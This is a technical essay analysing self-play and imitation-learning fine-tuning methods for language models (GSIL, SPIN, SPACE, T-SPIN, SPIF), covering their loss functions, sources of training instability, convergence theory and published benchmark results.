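The ratio of two distributions is easier to estimate than the distributions themselves. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) gives the reason: anyone who knows both distributions can compute their ratio, but the ratio is not enough to recover either one. A classifier can estimate it from samples. Mix equal numbers of demonstrations and answers from $\pi_t$, and train a score $s(x,y)$ to tell them apart with the loss

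$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\left[\log\sigma(s(x,y))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\log\big(1-\sigma(s(x,y'))\big)\right]$$

For each answer, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(s)$ equals $\pi_E/(\pi_E+\pi_t)$, the true probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. This happens when $s$ equals the reward, $\log(\pi_E/\pi_t)$. For answer A, the best classifier gives a probability of $0.6/1.1 = 0.545$, and the score is again 0.18.

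A developer could stop here, use the classifier as a reward model and run reinforcement learning. GSIL avoids this with the closed form that DPO also relies on. For this reward, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_t(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)) = \pi_E(y|x)$$

and $Z(x)$ is exactly 1, because the demonstrator's probabilities already add up to 1. DPO needs pairs to cancel $Z(x)$. Here there is nothing to cancel, so the log-ratio $\log(\pi^*/\pi_t)$ is the reward of a single answer and the loss does not need pairs.

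The last step is to replace the classifier's score with the log-ratio of the policy in training. Training the classifier then trains the policy, without a separate discriminator or a reinforcement learning loop. The model still has to generate answers once per round. With two adjustable constants, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the result is

$$f_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} + \gamma$$

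$$L_{\mathrm{GSIL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\left[\log\sigma(f_\theta(x,y))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\log\big(1-\sigma(f_\theta(x,y'))\big)\right]$$

### The family of losses

This is the logistic version. Statisticians have proposed many other losses for classification and ratio estimation. Xiao and colleagues turn six of them into alignment methods by using the same $f_\theta$ in each. KLIEP stands for Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, and LSIF stands for least-squares importance fitting.

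| Loss | Term for demonstrations | Term for the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-f})$ | $\log(1+e^{f})$ |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-f)$ | $\max(0,\,1+f)$ |
| Brier | $(1-\sigma(f))^2$ | $\sigma(f)^2$ |
| Exponential | $e^{-f/2}$ | $e^{f/2}$ |
| KLIEP | $-f$ | $e^{f}$ |
| LSIF | $-e^{f}$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{2f}$ |

Setting the derivative to zero shows that, for a single answer, five of the six losses reach their minimum at $f = \log(\pi_E/\pi_t)$. The hinge loss instead reaches its minimum at $f = 1$ if the demonstrator gives the answer more often than the old model and at $f = -1$ if less often, whatever the size of the difference. It can therefore sort answers into two classes but does not estimate a density ratio.

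KLIEP is also odd because it reduces to ordinary SFT when $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, which the paper does not mention. Its second term is then the average of $\pi_\theta/\pi_t$ over answers from $\pi_t$, which is always 1 because it adds up $\pi_\theta$ over all possible answers. Only the first term can change, and apart from a constant it is the SFT loss. So a family of losses derived from the reverse KL includes one that minimises the forward KL.

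### What beta and gamma do

Xiao and colleagues introduce $\beta$ as an exponent on the density ratio, to trade bias against variance in the estimate. In the final loss, it determines how far the policy must move to reach a given score. If the classifier sets a target score of 0.18, answer A has to become 1.2 times as likely as before when $\beta$ is 1, and about 6 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.1. This fits their finding that a small $\beta$ usually worked better and that a large one kept the model too close to the old policy.

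But with $\beta$ below 1, the demonstrations' distribution is generally no longer the optimum of the loss. The following derivation is not in the paper. Setting $f_\theta$ equal to $\log(\pi_E/\pi_t)$ and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = e^{-\gamma/\beta}\,\pi_t(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the right-hand side is $\pi_E$. With other values, it usually does not sum to 1 over the possible answers, so no policy can satisfy the equation for every answer, and minimising the loss trades off the errors between them. In the two-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the right-hand side is 3.10 for A and 0.05 for B. Minimising the loss over probabilities that sum to 1 gives A about 0.95, compared with 0.60 in the demonstrations. A second round of exact minimisation, starting from 0.95, would lower A to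 about 0.01.

If the old policy already matches the demonstrations and $\gamma$ is 0, a round changes nothing, so the demonstration distribution remains a fixed point of training. Real rounds also take many small steps and stop well before the exact minimum. But a small $\beta$ makes GSIL exaggerate the difference between the demonstrator and the model, and the paper's preferred settings are the furthest from exact imitation.

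The other constant, $\gamma$, comes from Bayes' rule. If demonstrations are $\alpha$ times as common as the model's own answers in the classifier's training data, the ideal score is the log-ratio plus $\gamma = \log\alpha$. Xiao and colleagues describe $e^\gamma$ as extra weight on the demonstrations. They report that raising $\gamma$ improved accuracy and suggest that a greater focus on demonstrations explains it.

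The loss as printed does not support that explanation, since it weights the two kinds of answer equally whatever the value of $\gamma$. At the start of a round, when every log-ratio is zero, training raises the probability of each demonstration with strength $1-\sigma(\gamma)$ and lowers the probability of each of the model's answers with strength $\sigma(\gamma)$, both multiplied by $\beta$. Ignoring that shared factor, both strengths are 0.5 at $\gamma = 0$. At $\gamma = 2$ they are 0.12 and 0.88, so a larger $\gamma$ puts more emphasis on the model's own answers. The benefit of a larger $\gamma$ therefore probably did not come from extra attention to demonstrations.

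In SPACE, Wang and colleagues give a consistent version. They generate $\mu$ answers for each demonstration, multiply the second term of the logistic loss by $\mu$, and shift the score by $-\log\mu$ to match. They also leave out $\beta$, and prove that the demonstrations' distribution is then the exact optimum.

### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

Xiao and colleagues tested GSIL on Zephyr-7b-sft, a version of Mistral-7B. They took the demonstrations from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 62,000 prompts with answers written by various language models. In rounds 2 and 3, GSIL generated new answers with the previous round's model. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and a solution counts only if it passes the problem's tests.

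| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28.13 | 26.82 | 6.25 | 40.35 |
| SPIN | 28.63 | 31.70 | 6.47 | 53.98 |
| GSIL, logistic, round 1 | 31.84 | 36.58 | 6.89 | 55.43 |
| GSIL, logistic, round 2 | 31.95 | 39.27 | 6.91 | 56.73 |
| GSIL, logistic, round 3 | 30.51 | 42.15 | 6.97 | 57.81 |

After one round, GSIL scored 3.2 points above SPIN on GSM8K and 4.9 points (eight problems) above it on HumanEval. Further rounds improved the HumanEval score, but the GSM8K score fell to 30.51 in the third, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to possible overfitting. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the logistic version scored 57.76, slightly below the SFT model's 58.28.

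The other five losses scored between 28.81 and 30.71 on GSM8K and between 31.09 and 35.97 on HumanEval. LSIF had the lowest HumanEval score of the five, solving one problem fewer than SPIN. The hinge loss did about as well as the rest, with 30.63 on GSM8K and 32.31 on HumanEval, even though it does not estimate a density ratio, so I doubt that accurate ratio estimation produces the gains.

The comparison with SPIN somewhat favours GSIL, because Xiao and colleagues tried more settings for GSIL. They tried three values of $\beta$ for both methods, but for GSIL they also tried three values of $\gamma$, which makes nine combinations, and had six losses to choose from. SPIN cannot use $\gamma$, because a constant added to both scores in a pair cancels. SPIN's small gain on GSM8K is also surprising, since the first round alone added more than eight points in Chen and colleagues' original experiment.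 The data and test set-up differed, so the gains are not directly comparable, and SPIN's weakness here may depend on this dataset or these settings.

The comparison with SFT has a more serious problem. *SimPO* (2024), a paper on preference learning, reports that a Mistral-7B model trained with SFT on UltraChat alone scores 58.28 on ARC, 40.35 on TruthfulQA, 76.40 on a set of pronoun puzzles and 28.13 on GSM8K. All four scores are identical to those in GSIL's "SFT" row, so that row almost certainly shows the starting model, which had never been trained on UltraFeedback. If so, the gap between SFT and GSIL reflects both a new loss and 62,000 new demonstrations, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

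SFT on the same 62,000 answers would be the natural control. It could do well, given the gains from further SFT in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. *SimPO* reports GSM8K scores of 4.78, 33.06, 33.74 and 42.15 for four methods that combine an ordinary SFT term on the preferred UltraFeedback answers with a comparison against rejected ones. Three of these scores beat GSIL's, but the four vary so widely that they are only weak evidence of what SFT alone would achieve.

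### Preference judgements inside the demonstrations

Xiao and colleagues present GSIL as a method for developers who have demonstrations but no preference labels. However, both of their datasets are preference datasets. In UltraFeedback, each prompt has four answers, which GPT-4 scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The answer with the highest average score was labeled "chosen". Xiao and colleagues used these chosen answers as demonstrations and discarded the rejected ones.

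The loss doesn't compare answers, but earlier comparisons determined which answers it trains on. Suppose each of the four answers to a prompt independently has a 50% chance of being good. Picking one at random gives a good answer for half of the prompts, while a judge who always recognises a good answer will find one for 94%. A model that imitates the selected answers benefits from this judging, even though its training data contains no preference labels.

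*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, gives a theoretical argument for the same view. It shows that fitting a reward model to preference pairs is equivalent to imitating the distribution of chosen answers, if one approximates the reference policy by the two recorded answers. On this account, training on chosen answers already does part of what RLHF does.

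That paper's method, direct imitation learning (DIL), repeats much of GSIL's derivation but uses the rejected answers as the contrast. Its main loss is LSIF without $\beta$ or $\gamma$. On a Mistral-7B model with the same starting scores, also trained on UltraFeedback, DIL reached 63.31 on ARC and 32.19 on GSM8K, compared with 58.79 and 30.40 for GSIL with LSIF. Rejected answers seem to provide a benefit beyond that of selecting the chosen ones, although the two papers may have used different settings.

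GSIL's results may not carry over to ordinary demonstrations, which are written once per prompt and never compared with alternatives, though this doesn't make the method less useful to someone who has carefully selected ones. A simple test would be to train on a randomly chosen one of the four UltraFeedback answers to each prompt and measure how much of the gain remains. Xiao and colleagues do not report such a test.

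### The safety-dialogue test

The second experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model, and Anthropic-HH, a collection of about 170,000 dialogues between people and an assistant. Each dialogue ends with two answers from a language model, and a person marked the more helpful and harmless one. Xiao and colleagues again trained only on the chosen answers. For each test prompt, GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answer with the chosen one. GSIL won about 60% of these comparisons, more than SFT or SPIN.

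A model that exactly reproduced the distribution of chosen answers should win about half the time against those answers. A rate of 60% suggests that GSIL did something other than match its demonstrations. The small-$\beta$ calculation offers one possible reason, since exaggerating the difference between the demonstrations and the old model could move the policy past the demonstrations, toward answers that GPT-4 rates more highly. Beating the chosen answers is also not a very demanding standard, because the better of two model-written answers can still be poor.

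Two published examples show what GPT-4 rewarded. In one, a user asks for an identification card with false details. The SPIN model offers to make a fake card, and the GSIL model declines, which is a clear improvement. In the other, a user wants an executive's home address. The SPIN model agrees to look in a directory, while the GSIL model replies that it is not sure what the user means. GPT-4 preferred the GSIL reply because it avoided the request, but the reply looks more like confusion than a considered refusal. GPT-4 had to choose the "more helpful and harmless" answer, so a win does not show which quality improved.

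### Does the reverse KL explain the gains?

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy equals the demonstrator and positive otherwise. If the model can represent the demonstrator, and has enough data and training to find it, both objectives lead to the same policy. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers. Their case for the reverse KL therefore depends on the model being unable to match the data.

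GSIL's derivation no longer holds under misfit, though, because the policy may be unable to represent the closed form $\pi^* = \pi_t\exp(r)$. Once the policy's log-ratio replaces the classifier's score, training minimises a classification loss, which for a limited model is not the same as minimising the reverse KL.

The calculation from the previous section shows how much this matters. At the start of a round the gradient of the logistic GSIL loss, averaged over all possible answers, is

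$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{GSIL}} = -\beta\big(1-\sigma(\gamma)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right] + \beta\,\sigma(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'|x)\right]$$

The second expectation is zero, as it was for SPIN, so the first step points in the same direction as an SFT step. Repeated rounds can converge only where the SFT loss also has zero gradient.

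For example, SFT leaves the letter writer that cannot coordinate its greeting with its closing line at $p = 0.625$. The reverse KL would take it to $p \approx 0.945$, where it would write far fewer mixed letters. With $\gamma = 0$ and any value of $\beta$, a GSIL round that starts from 0.625 has its minimum at 0.625, so the model keeps writing the mixed letters that the reverse KL was chosen to avoid.

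The experiments do not confirm the explanation, because GSIL differs from the SFT baseline in its data as well as its loss, and unlike SPIN, it scores answers separately. Xiao and colleagues also suggest that GSIL outperforms SPIN because it keeps the probability of the demonstrations from falling during training. This second explanation seems more promising because it concerns how the model changes over many training steps, which the ideal calculations leave out.

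## Why self-play training becomes unstable, and the proposed repairs

Researchers call self-play fine-tuning unstable because a model's scores can rise for a few rounds and then fall. In *SPACE*, Wang and colleagues ran SPIN for five rounds on the pre-trained version of Mistral-7B. The model's GSM8K score began at 37.68 and then went to 38.29, 32.85, 40.26, 34.87 and 34.70. The benchmark has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error from the choice of problems alone is about 1.3 points, much less than the larger swings. The problem is less visible in shorter runs. When Li and colleagues ran SPIN for three rounds, its average over four benchmarks rose every round on Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, and fell by only 0.09 points in the last round on Qwen3-14B.

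Four faults could contribute to this instability. The loss can fall while the demonstrations become less likely, the training signal can fade as the model improves, the reward implied by the loss has no limit, and the exact solution of a round can overshoot the demonstrations. Each published repair addresses some of these faults but not all of them.

### A falling loss can hide a less likely demonstration

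SPIN's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratio scores, one for the demonstration and one for the model's sample. Suppose that, partway through a round, the demonstration scores −1 and the sample scores −5. The difference is 4, so the loss is $\log(1+e^{-4}) = 0.018$, down from 0.693 at the start of the round. This pair now has little further effect on training, yet the demonstration's negative score means that it is less likely than when the round began. With $\lambda = 0.1$, its log-probability has fallen by 10. If the answer is 200 tokens long, the probability of each token has fallen by about 5% on average.

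The logistic GSIL loss scores each answer separately. For the same scores with $\gamma = 0$, it is $\log(1+e^{1}) + \log(1+e^{-5}) = 1.32$, barely below its starting value of 1.39. Almost all of this loss comes from the demonstration. If the scores were 2 and −2, the SPIN loss would still be 0.018, but the GSIL loss would drop to 0.25.

Both scores can fall together because a language model uses the same parameters for every answer. A demonstration and a sample for the same prompt often share words and phrases, so a training step that makes the sample less likely can also make the demonstration less likely. The lost probability goes to other answers that appear in no training pair and may be better or worse. DPO has the same weakness, as the earlier example with three possible answers showed.

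In Wang and colleagues' plots of the first training round, the scores of both demonstrations and samples fell under SPIN, and the gap between them widened only because the samples' scores fell faster. Under SPACE, their replacement for SPIN, the demonstrations' scores rose while the samples' scores fell. In SPACE's second and third rounds, the demonstrations' scores stayed around zero, so the gap grew mainly because the model was moving away from its own samples.

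It is less clear how much harm the falling scores do. After one round of SPIN, the average over ten benchmarks rose from 44.88 to 46.69 for the SFT version of Mistral-7B and barely changed for the pre-trained version.

A score also measures how much a probability has changed rather than how high it is. If training raises a demonstration's probability from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-38}$ and lowers a sample's from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-21}$, the demonstration has the higher score, but the model is still far more likely to write the sample. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang and colleagues found this mismatch in nearly half the cases they examined during SPIN's second round. They treat it as a defect, but some mismatch is expected because the samples are answers the old model was inclined to give. Even a model that matched its demonstrator perfectly would not give demonstrations a higher probability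 than its own samples on average, because both would come from the same distribution.

### Does the signal fade as the samples improve?

In both of their papers, Wang and colleagues attribute SPIN's decline to a vanishing training signal. If a sample is identical to the demonstration, the two scores cancel and the loss for that pair is 0.693 under any policy. They conclude that, as samples come to resemble demonstrations, any policy becomes optimal and the loss no longer guides training.

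The algebra is correct for one pair of identical answers, but a model can match its demonstrator without every pair being identical. In the earlier example, the demonstrator gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model now does the same, the two answers in a pair still differ 48% of the time, and any change to the model would raise the average loss over those pairs. With $\lambda = 1$, moving A's probability to 80% would raise the average loss over all pairs from 0.693 to 0.749. The loss therefore has a clear minimum at the model's current policy. Every policy would be optimal only if the demonstrator and the model both always gave the same answer.

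A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. As the model's distribution approaches that of the demonstrations, the average training update shrinks towards zero, but the random differences within individual pairs do not. With one demonstration per prompt, these differences do not fully cancel, and the model may learn chance features of the data. Scoring demonstrations and samples separately does not remove this problem, because the logistic GSIL loss, like SPIN's, starts each round by weighting all demonstrations equally and all samples equally.

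### A reward without a limit

With unlimited data, the best score for an answer is finite if the demonstrator and the old model both sometimes give that answer. But in real training sets, long answers almost never repeat, so a given answer usually appears only as a demonstration or only as a sample. The logistic loss then keeps falling as the gap between the scores of demonstrations and samples widens and the sample's probability approaches zero. The logistic versions of GSIL and SPACE also lack a finite minimum on such data.

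Li and colleagues found signs of this in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the parameters. Under SPIN it began near $10^4$ and quickly fell to about $10^{-4}$. The logistic loss weights a pair by $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal. If the falling weight accounted for the whole drop, the gap would have reached about 19. Pairs that are too similar would have kept weights near 0.5, so the gradient more likely vanished because the model had learned to separate demonstrations from samples too easily. This is nearly the opposite of the explanation in the previous section.

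Limiting the gap alone may not be enough to stabilize training. Wang and colleagues also tested a self-play version of IPO, a preference method whose squared loss is lowest at a fixed, finite gap. With the SFT version of Mistral-7B, the GSM8K score rose to 32.26 in the second round, then fell to 16.72 in the third and stayed below 18. IPO constrains only the gap between the two scores being compared, so both of those scores could have fallen together, but the experiment does not establish the cause of the drop.

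### Exact rounds can overshoot

The fourth fault follows from SPIN's closed-form update. For any two answers, let $L_t$ be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities under the model in round $t$, and $L_E$ the same quantity for the demonstrator. The update then becomes

$$L_{t+1} - L_E = \left(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)(L_t - L_E)$$

Each round multiplies the error by $1 - 1/\lambda$. Repeated rounds converge only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda$ to be greater than 1/2. The papers do not state this condition, and Li and colleagues prove convergence only for $\lambda \ge 1$, where the error keeps its sign. Between 1/2 and 1, the model overshoots in alternating directions, by less each round.

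The table applies the formula to the same example, in which the demonstrator gives A 60% of the time and the model starts at 50%.

| $\lambda$ | Factor | A after round 1 | A after round 2 | A after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.549 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.663 | 0.556 | 0.628 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.692 | 0.500 | 0.692 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.983 | about $10^{-14}$ | almost 1 |

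At $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues used in most of their rounds, a learner that reached the exact minimum each round would swing between giving answer A almost always and almost never. Their model improved instead, because real training stops far from that minimum: developers use very small learning rates and make only a few passes over the data. The first step of a round points in the same direction as an SFT step, and a small move in that direction can help even if the minimum lies far beyond the demonstrations.

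In practice, $\lambda$ therefore helps limit how far the model can move in one round. With a smaller $\lambda$, an answer's log-probability must move further before its pair loses weight, so the model can change more. Overshooting should become more likely with higher learning rates or more passes over the data, which may help explain why researchers report such different results for SPIN.

### SPACE: classifying each answer separately

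SPACE uses noise contrastive estimation, an older statistical technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial samples. Here the model's own answers are the artificial samples. Let $\mu$ be the number of samples per demonstration and $r(x,y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_t(y|x))$. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y)-\log\mu)\big] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y')-\log\mu)\big)\big]$$

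Wang and colleagues used $\mu = 1$ in their main experiments, which makes their loss identical to the logistic GSIL loss with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ that Xiao and colleagues had published the year before. The SPACE experiments can therefore also serve as a five-round test of one GSIL setting.

Unlike SPIN, this loss does not become constant when a sample is identical to the demonstration. With $\mu = 1$ it is lowest at $r = 0$, where it equals 1.39, and it rises to 1.63 if the answer's log-probability moves by 1 in either direction. A repeated answer thus holds its own probability in place. SPACE also avoids overshooting, because its exact minimum is the demonstrations' distribution. The proof of its gradient formula shows why. For each answer $u$, the contribution to the gradient is

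$$-\,\frac{\mu\,\pi_t(u|x)}{\pi_\theta(u|x)+\mu\,\pi_t(u|x)}\,\big(\pi_E(u|x)-\pi_\theta(u|x)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(u|x)$$

Training raises the probability of answers that the model gives less often than the demonstrations do and lowers the probability of answers it gives more often. These changes stop when the two probabilities are equal.

As $\mu$ grows, the fraction at the front approaches 1. The $\pi_\theta$ terms then sum to zero over all possible answers, leaving the SFT gradient, so SPACE would become SFT with very many samples per demonstration. In the experiments, one, three and seven samples gave averages of 51.83, 51.83 and 51.75 after three rounds, so the extra samples brought no lasting benefit.

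The next table gives the average over ten benchmarks for the pre-trained and SFT versions of Mistral-7B. Both methods used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations.

| Starting model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Pre-trained | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
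| SFT | SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| SFT | SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

SPACE improved in every round on both models, which is good evidence that it is steadier than SPIN. Its advantage in quality is less consistent. On the SFT model, its final average is only 0.75 points above SPIN's best round, so a developer who stopped SPIN at that round would lose little. On the pre-trained model, the difference is 3.10 points, but part of the improvement may come from learning the demonstrations for the first time, since that model had not been through SFT.

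The theory does not explain why SPACE needs several rounds, since one exact round would reproduce the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues found that extra passes over the first round's samples soon stopped helping and never matched a second round with fresh samples. Fresh samples must therefore compensate for something the ideal analysis leaves out, probably each round's limited data and incomplete optimisation.

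### T-SPIN: adding answers from the initial model

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, tries to keep a signal alive after the samples have caught up with the demonstrations. It adds a third answer, $y_0$, which the initial model writes once before training starts. The loss prefers the demonstration $y$ to the current sample $y'$, and $y'$ to $y_0$:

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'|x)\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'|x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0|x)\big)\big]$$

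The scores are now log-probabilities, without a reference policy. Wang and colleagues derive this from the same kind of game as SPIN's, but replace the penalty for moving away from the old policy with a bonus for entropy, the spread of the policy over different answers. They set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, except in the first round, where $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model and $\beta$ is 0.

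T-SPIN raised the average score of the SFT version of Mistral-7B on a slightly different set of ten benchmarks from 38.56 to 39.75 after one round and to 43.47 after five, compared with 40.62 for SPIN. Almost nine tenths of T-SPIN's total gain came from GSM8K and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions.

A version without the $y_0$ term reached 41.79, so the initial model's answers added 1.68 points. The rest of the difference from SPIN probably comes from removing the reference policy. The $y_0$ term also made the GSM8K score more stable, keeping it between 40.64 and 40.71 from the second round to the fifth. Without the term, the score fell from 36.20 to 29.89 in the second round, rose to 41.71 in the fourth and then dropped to 38.12.

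These results are strong, but T-SPIN's loss has weaker theoretical properties than SPIN's. It lacks SPIN's guarantee that a model matching its demonstrations can stay unchanged. When samples and demonstrations come from the same distribution, the first half of the loss is lowest for a policy that gives every answer the same probability. In the two-answer example, if the initial model gave A half the time and the current model has reached exactly 60%, an exact T-SPIN round with the published settings would move A back to about 51%. This calculation is not from the paper, and the experiments stop well short of exact rounds.

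The loss still contains only differences, so the demonstration and the sample can both become less likely. Wang and colleagues report that demonstrations kept higher log-probabilities than samples during T-SPIN training, but this doesn't show whether the demonstrations became more likely. The preference for $y'$ over $y_0$ also assumes that newer answers are better, which is false whenever a round makes the model worse.

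The reported sizes of these effects also warrant some caution. The two papers by Wang and colleagues both trained SPIN on the same starting model with 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. After five rounds, one paper reports an IFEval score of 11.75 for SPIN and the other reports 22.88. Differences in set-up may explain this gap of about 11 points, but it is larger than most of the gains that either paper reports on a single benchmark.

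### SPIF: self-play as adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues treat self-play as a form of adversarial imitation learning, the two-player approach that GSIL was designed to avoid. Their basic game is

$$\max_r\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \psi(r)$$

The reward $r$ should favour the demonstrator, the policy $\pi$ should close the gap, and $\psi$ penalises unsuitable rewards.

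The choice of $\psi$ determines which distance between policy and demonstrator the game minimises. When rewards are confined to a fixed range, the game above minimises the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Li and colleagues show that passing the gap through a logistic function, as SPIN does, leads to a KL divergence. But SPIN does not confine its reward to a fixed range, so the reward can grow without limit.

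Their method, self-play imitation fine-tuning or SPIF, uses a penalty on the squared reward, $\psi(r) = \frac{c}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r^2]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^2]\big)$. The game then minimises a chi-squared divergence, which measures squared relative differences in probability, between the demonstrator and an equal mixture of demonstrator and policy. The best reward is

$$r^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\pi_E(y|x)-\pi(y|x)}{\pi_E(y|x)+\pi(y|x)}$$

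and always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. With $c = 2$, an answer that the demonstrator gives a thousand times as often as the model has a reward of 0.499. The log-ratio reward behind GSIL would be 6.9 and would keep growing with the ratio.

Substituting the log-ratio for the reward, as SPIN does, gives a regression loss. Write $f = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$, and let $\lambda$ scale it as in SPIN:

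$$L_{\mathrm{SPIF}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\Big[\big(\lambda f-\tfrac{1}{c}\big)^2\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\Big[\big(\lambda f+\tfrac{1}{c}\big)^2\Big] + \tfrac{\zeta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f^2\big]$$

The first two terms pull demonstrations towards $1/c$ and samples towards $-1/c$. The third, averaged over both kinds of answer, discourages any large change in probability. Because each answer has its own target, the loss now rises when a demonstration's probability falls.

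The published settings suggest that the third term limits the policy more than the chi-squared targets do. Li and colleagues used $c = 2$ and $\lambda = \zeta = 0.001$. With these values, a score of 0.5 requires $f = 500$, which would make a demonstration $e^{500}$ times as likely. Few demonstrations start with a probability low enough for that. When the third term is included, setting the derivative to zero gives $f$ of only about 1 for an answer found only among the demonstrations, making it about 2.7 times as likely. In the two-answer example, one exact round would raise A from 0.50 to about 0.55, compared with almost 1 without the third term. The paper does not include this working either.

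In practice, removing the third term only slightly lowered the average on Qwen3-4B after three rounds, from 66.67 to 66.04. As with SPIN, short training with small steps seems to prevent most of the overshooting that exact minimisation would cause. Li and colleagues do report steadier training with SPIF. Its gradient norm mostly stayed between $10^1$ and $10^2$, and its rewards were much smaller than SPIN's but still separated demonstrations from samples.

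### What the convergence bound covers

Li and colleagues also bound how far a general version of their algorithm can be from the solution of the game after $K$ rounds. Let $J(\pi,r)$ be the demonstrator's average reward minus the policy's, and let $\bar\pi$ and $\bar r$ be the averages of all policies and rewards over the rounds. The duality gap satisfies

$$\max_r J(\bar\pi,r)-\min_\pi J(\pi,\bar r) \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(D+B)\,R_{\max}^2}{\sqrt{K}}\right)$$

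The gap measures how much either player could still gain by changing its strategy. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward allowed, $D$ is the largest KL divergence from the demonstrator to any available policy, and $B$ describes the size of the set of rewards. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound.

The theorem assumes realisability, meaning that the model can represent the demonstrator exactly and that the true reward is among those allowed. It applies only to the linear form of the game, not to the logistic SPIN loss. It also requires $\lambda$ and $\zeta$ to grow with $\sqrt{K}$, whereas the experiments kept both fixed.

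The guarantee applies to the average over rounds, but developers use the last model. The $\lambda = 0.5$ row in the overshooting table shows how much this can matter, although it comes from SPIN's update. The model alternates between 0.692 and 0.500, so the average, 0.596, is almost exactly right even though each model is wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on averages as a limitation.

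The SPIF paper presents the smaller $R_{\max}$ as the method's theoretical advantage. The bound is informative only if $R_{\max}$ is finite. But halving every reward also halves the duality gap without changing any policy, so part of the improvement is just a change of units. The policy update depends on the reward divided by $\lambda$, so a developer could get the same update from larger rewards by raising $\lambda$ in proportion.

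### Results on Qwen3 and Mistral

Li and colleagues also included SPACE and SPIF in their comparison of SFT and SPIN, which used five random seeds. The table gives the scores on each benchmark after three self-play rounds. HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common-sense inference.

| Model | Benchmark | Start | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | ARC | 51.62 | 54.46 | 55.12 | 56.84 | 57.11 |
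| Qwen3-4B | MMLU | 68.33 | 68.58 | 68.06 | 68.16 | 68.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | HellaSwag | 67.57 | 69.68 | 68.32 | 70.34 | 71.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | WinoGrande | 65.43 | 66.80 | 67.61 | 67.45 | 68.82 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 53.33 | 54.24 | 54.60 | 54.16 | 54.70 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 53.18 | 54.08 | 54.38 | 55.02 | 55.24 |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 74.47 | 76.11 | 75.47 | 76.60 | 77.14 |
| Mistral-7B | WinoGrande | 71.67 | 72.77 | 73.42 | 73.45 | 75.02 |
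| Qwen3-14B | ARC | 58.70 | 59.02 | 59.80 | 59.93 | 60.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | MMLU | 77.97 | 77.76 | 77.96 | 77.81 | 78.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | HellaSwag | 81.34 | 82.54 | 82.62 | 83.08 | 83.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | WinoGrande | 73.64 | 73.82 | 73.02 | 73.64 | 74.43 |

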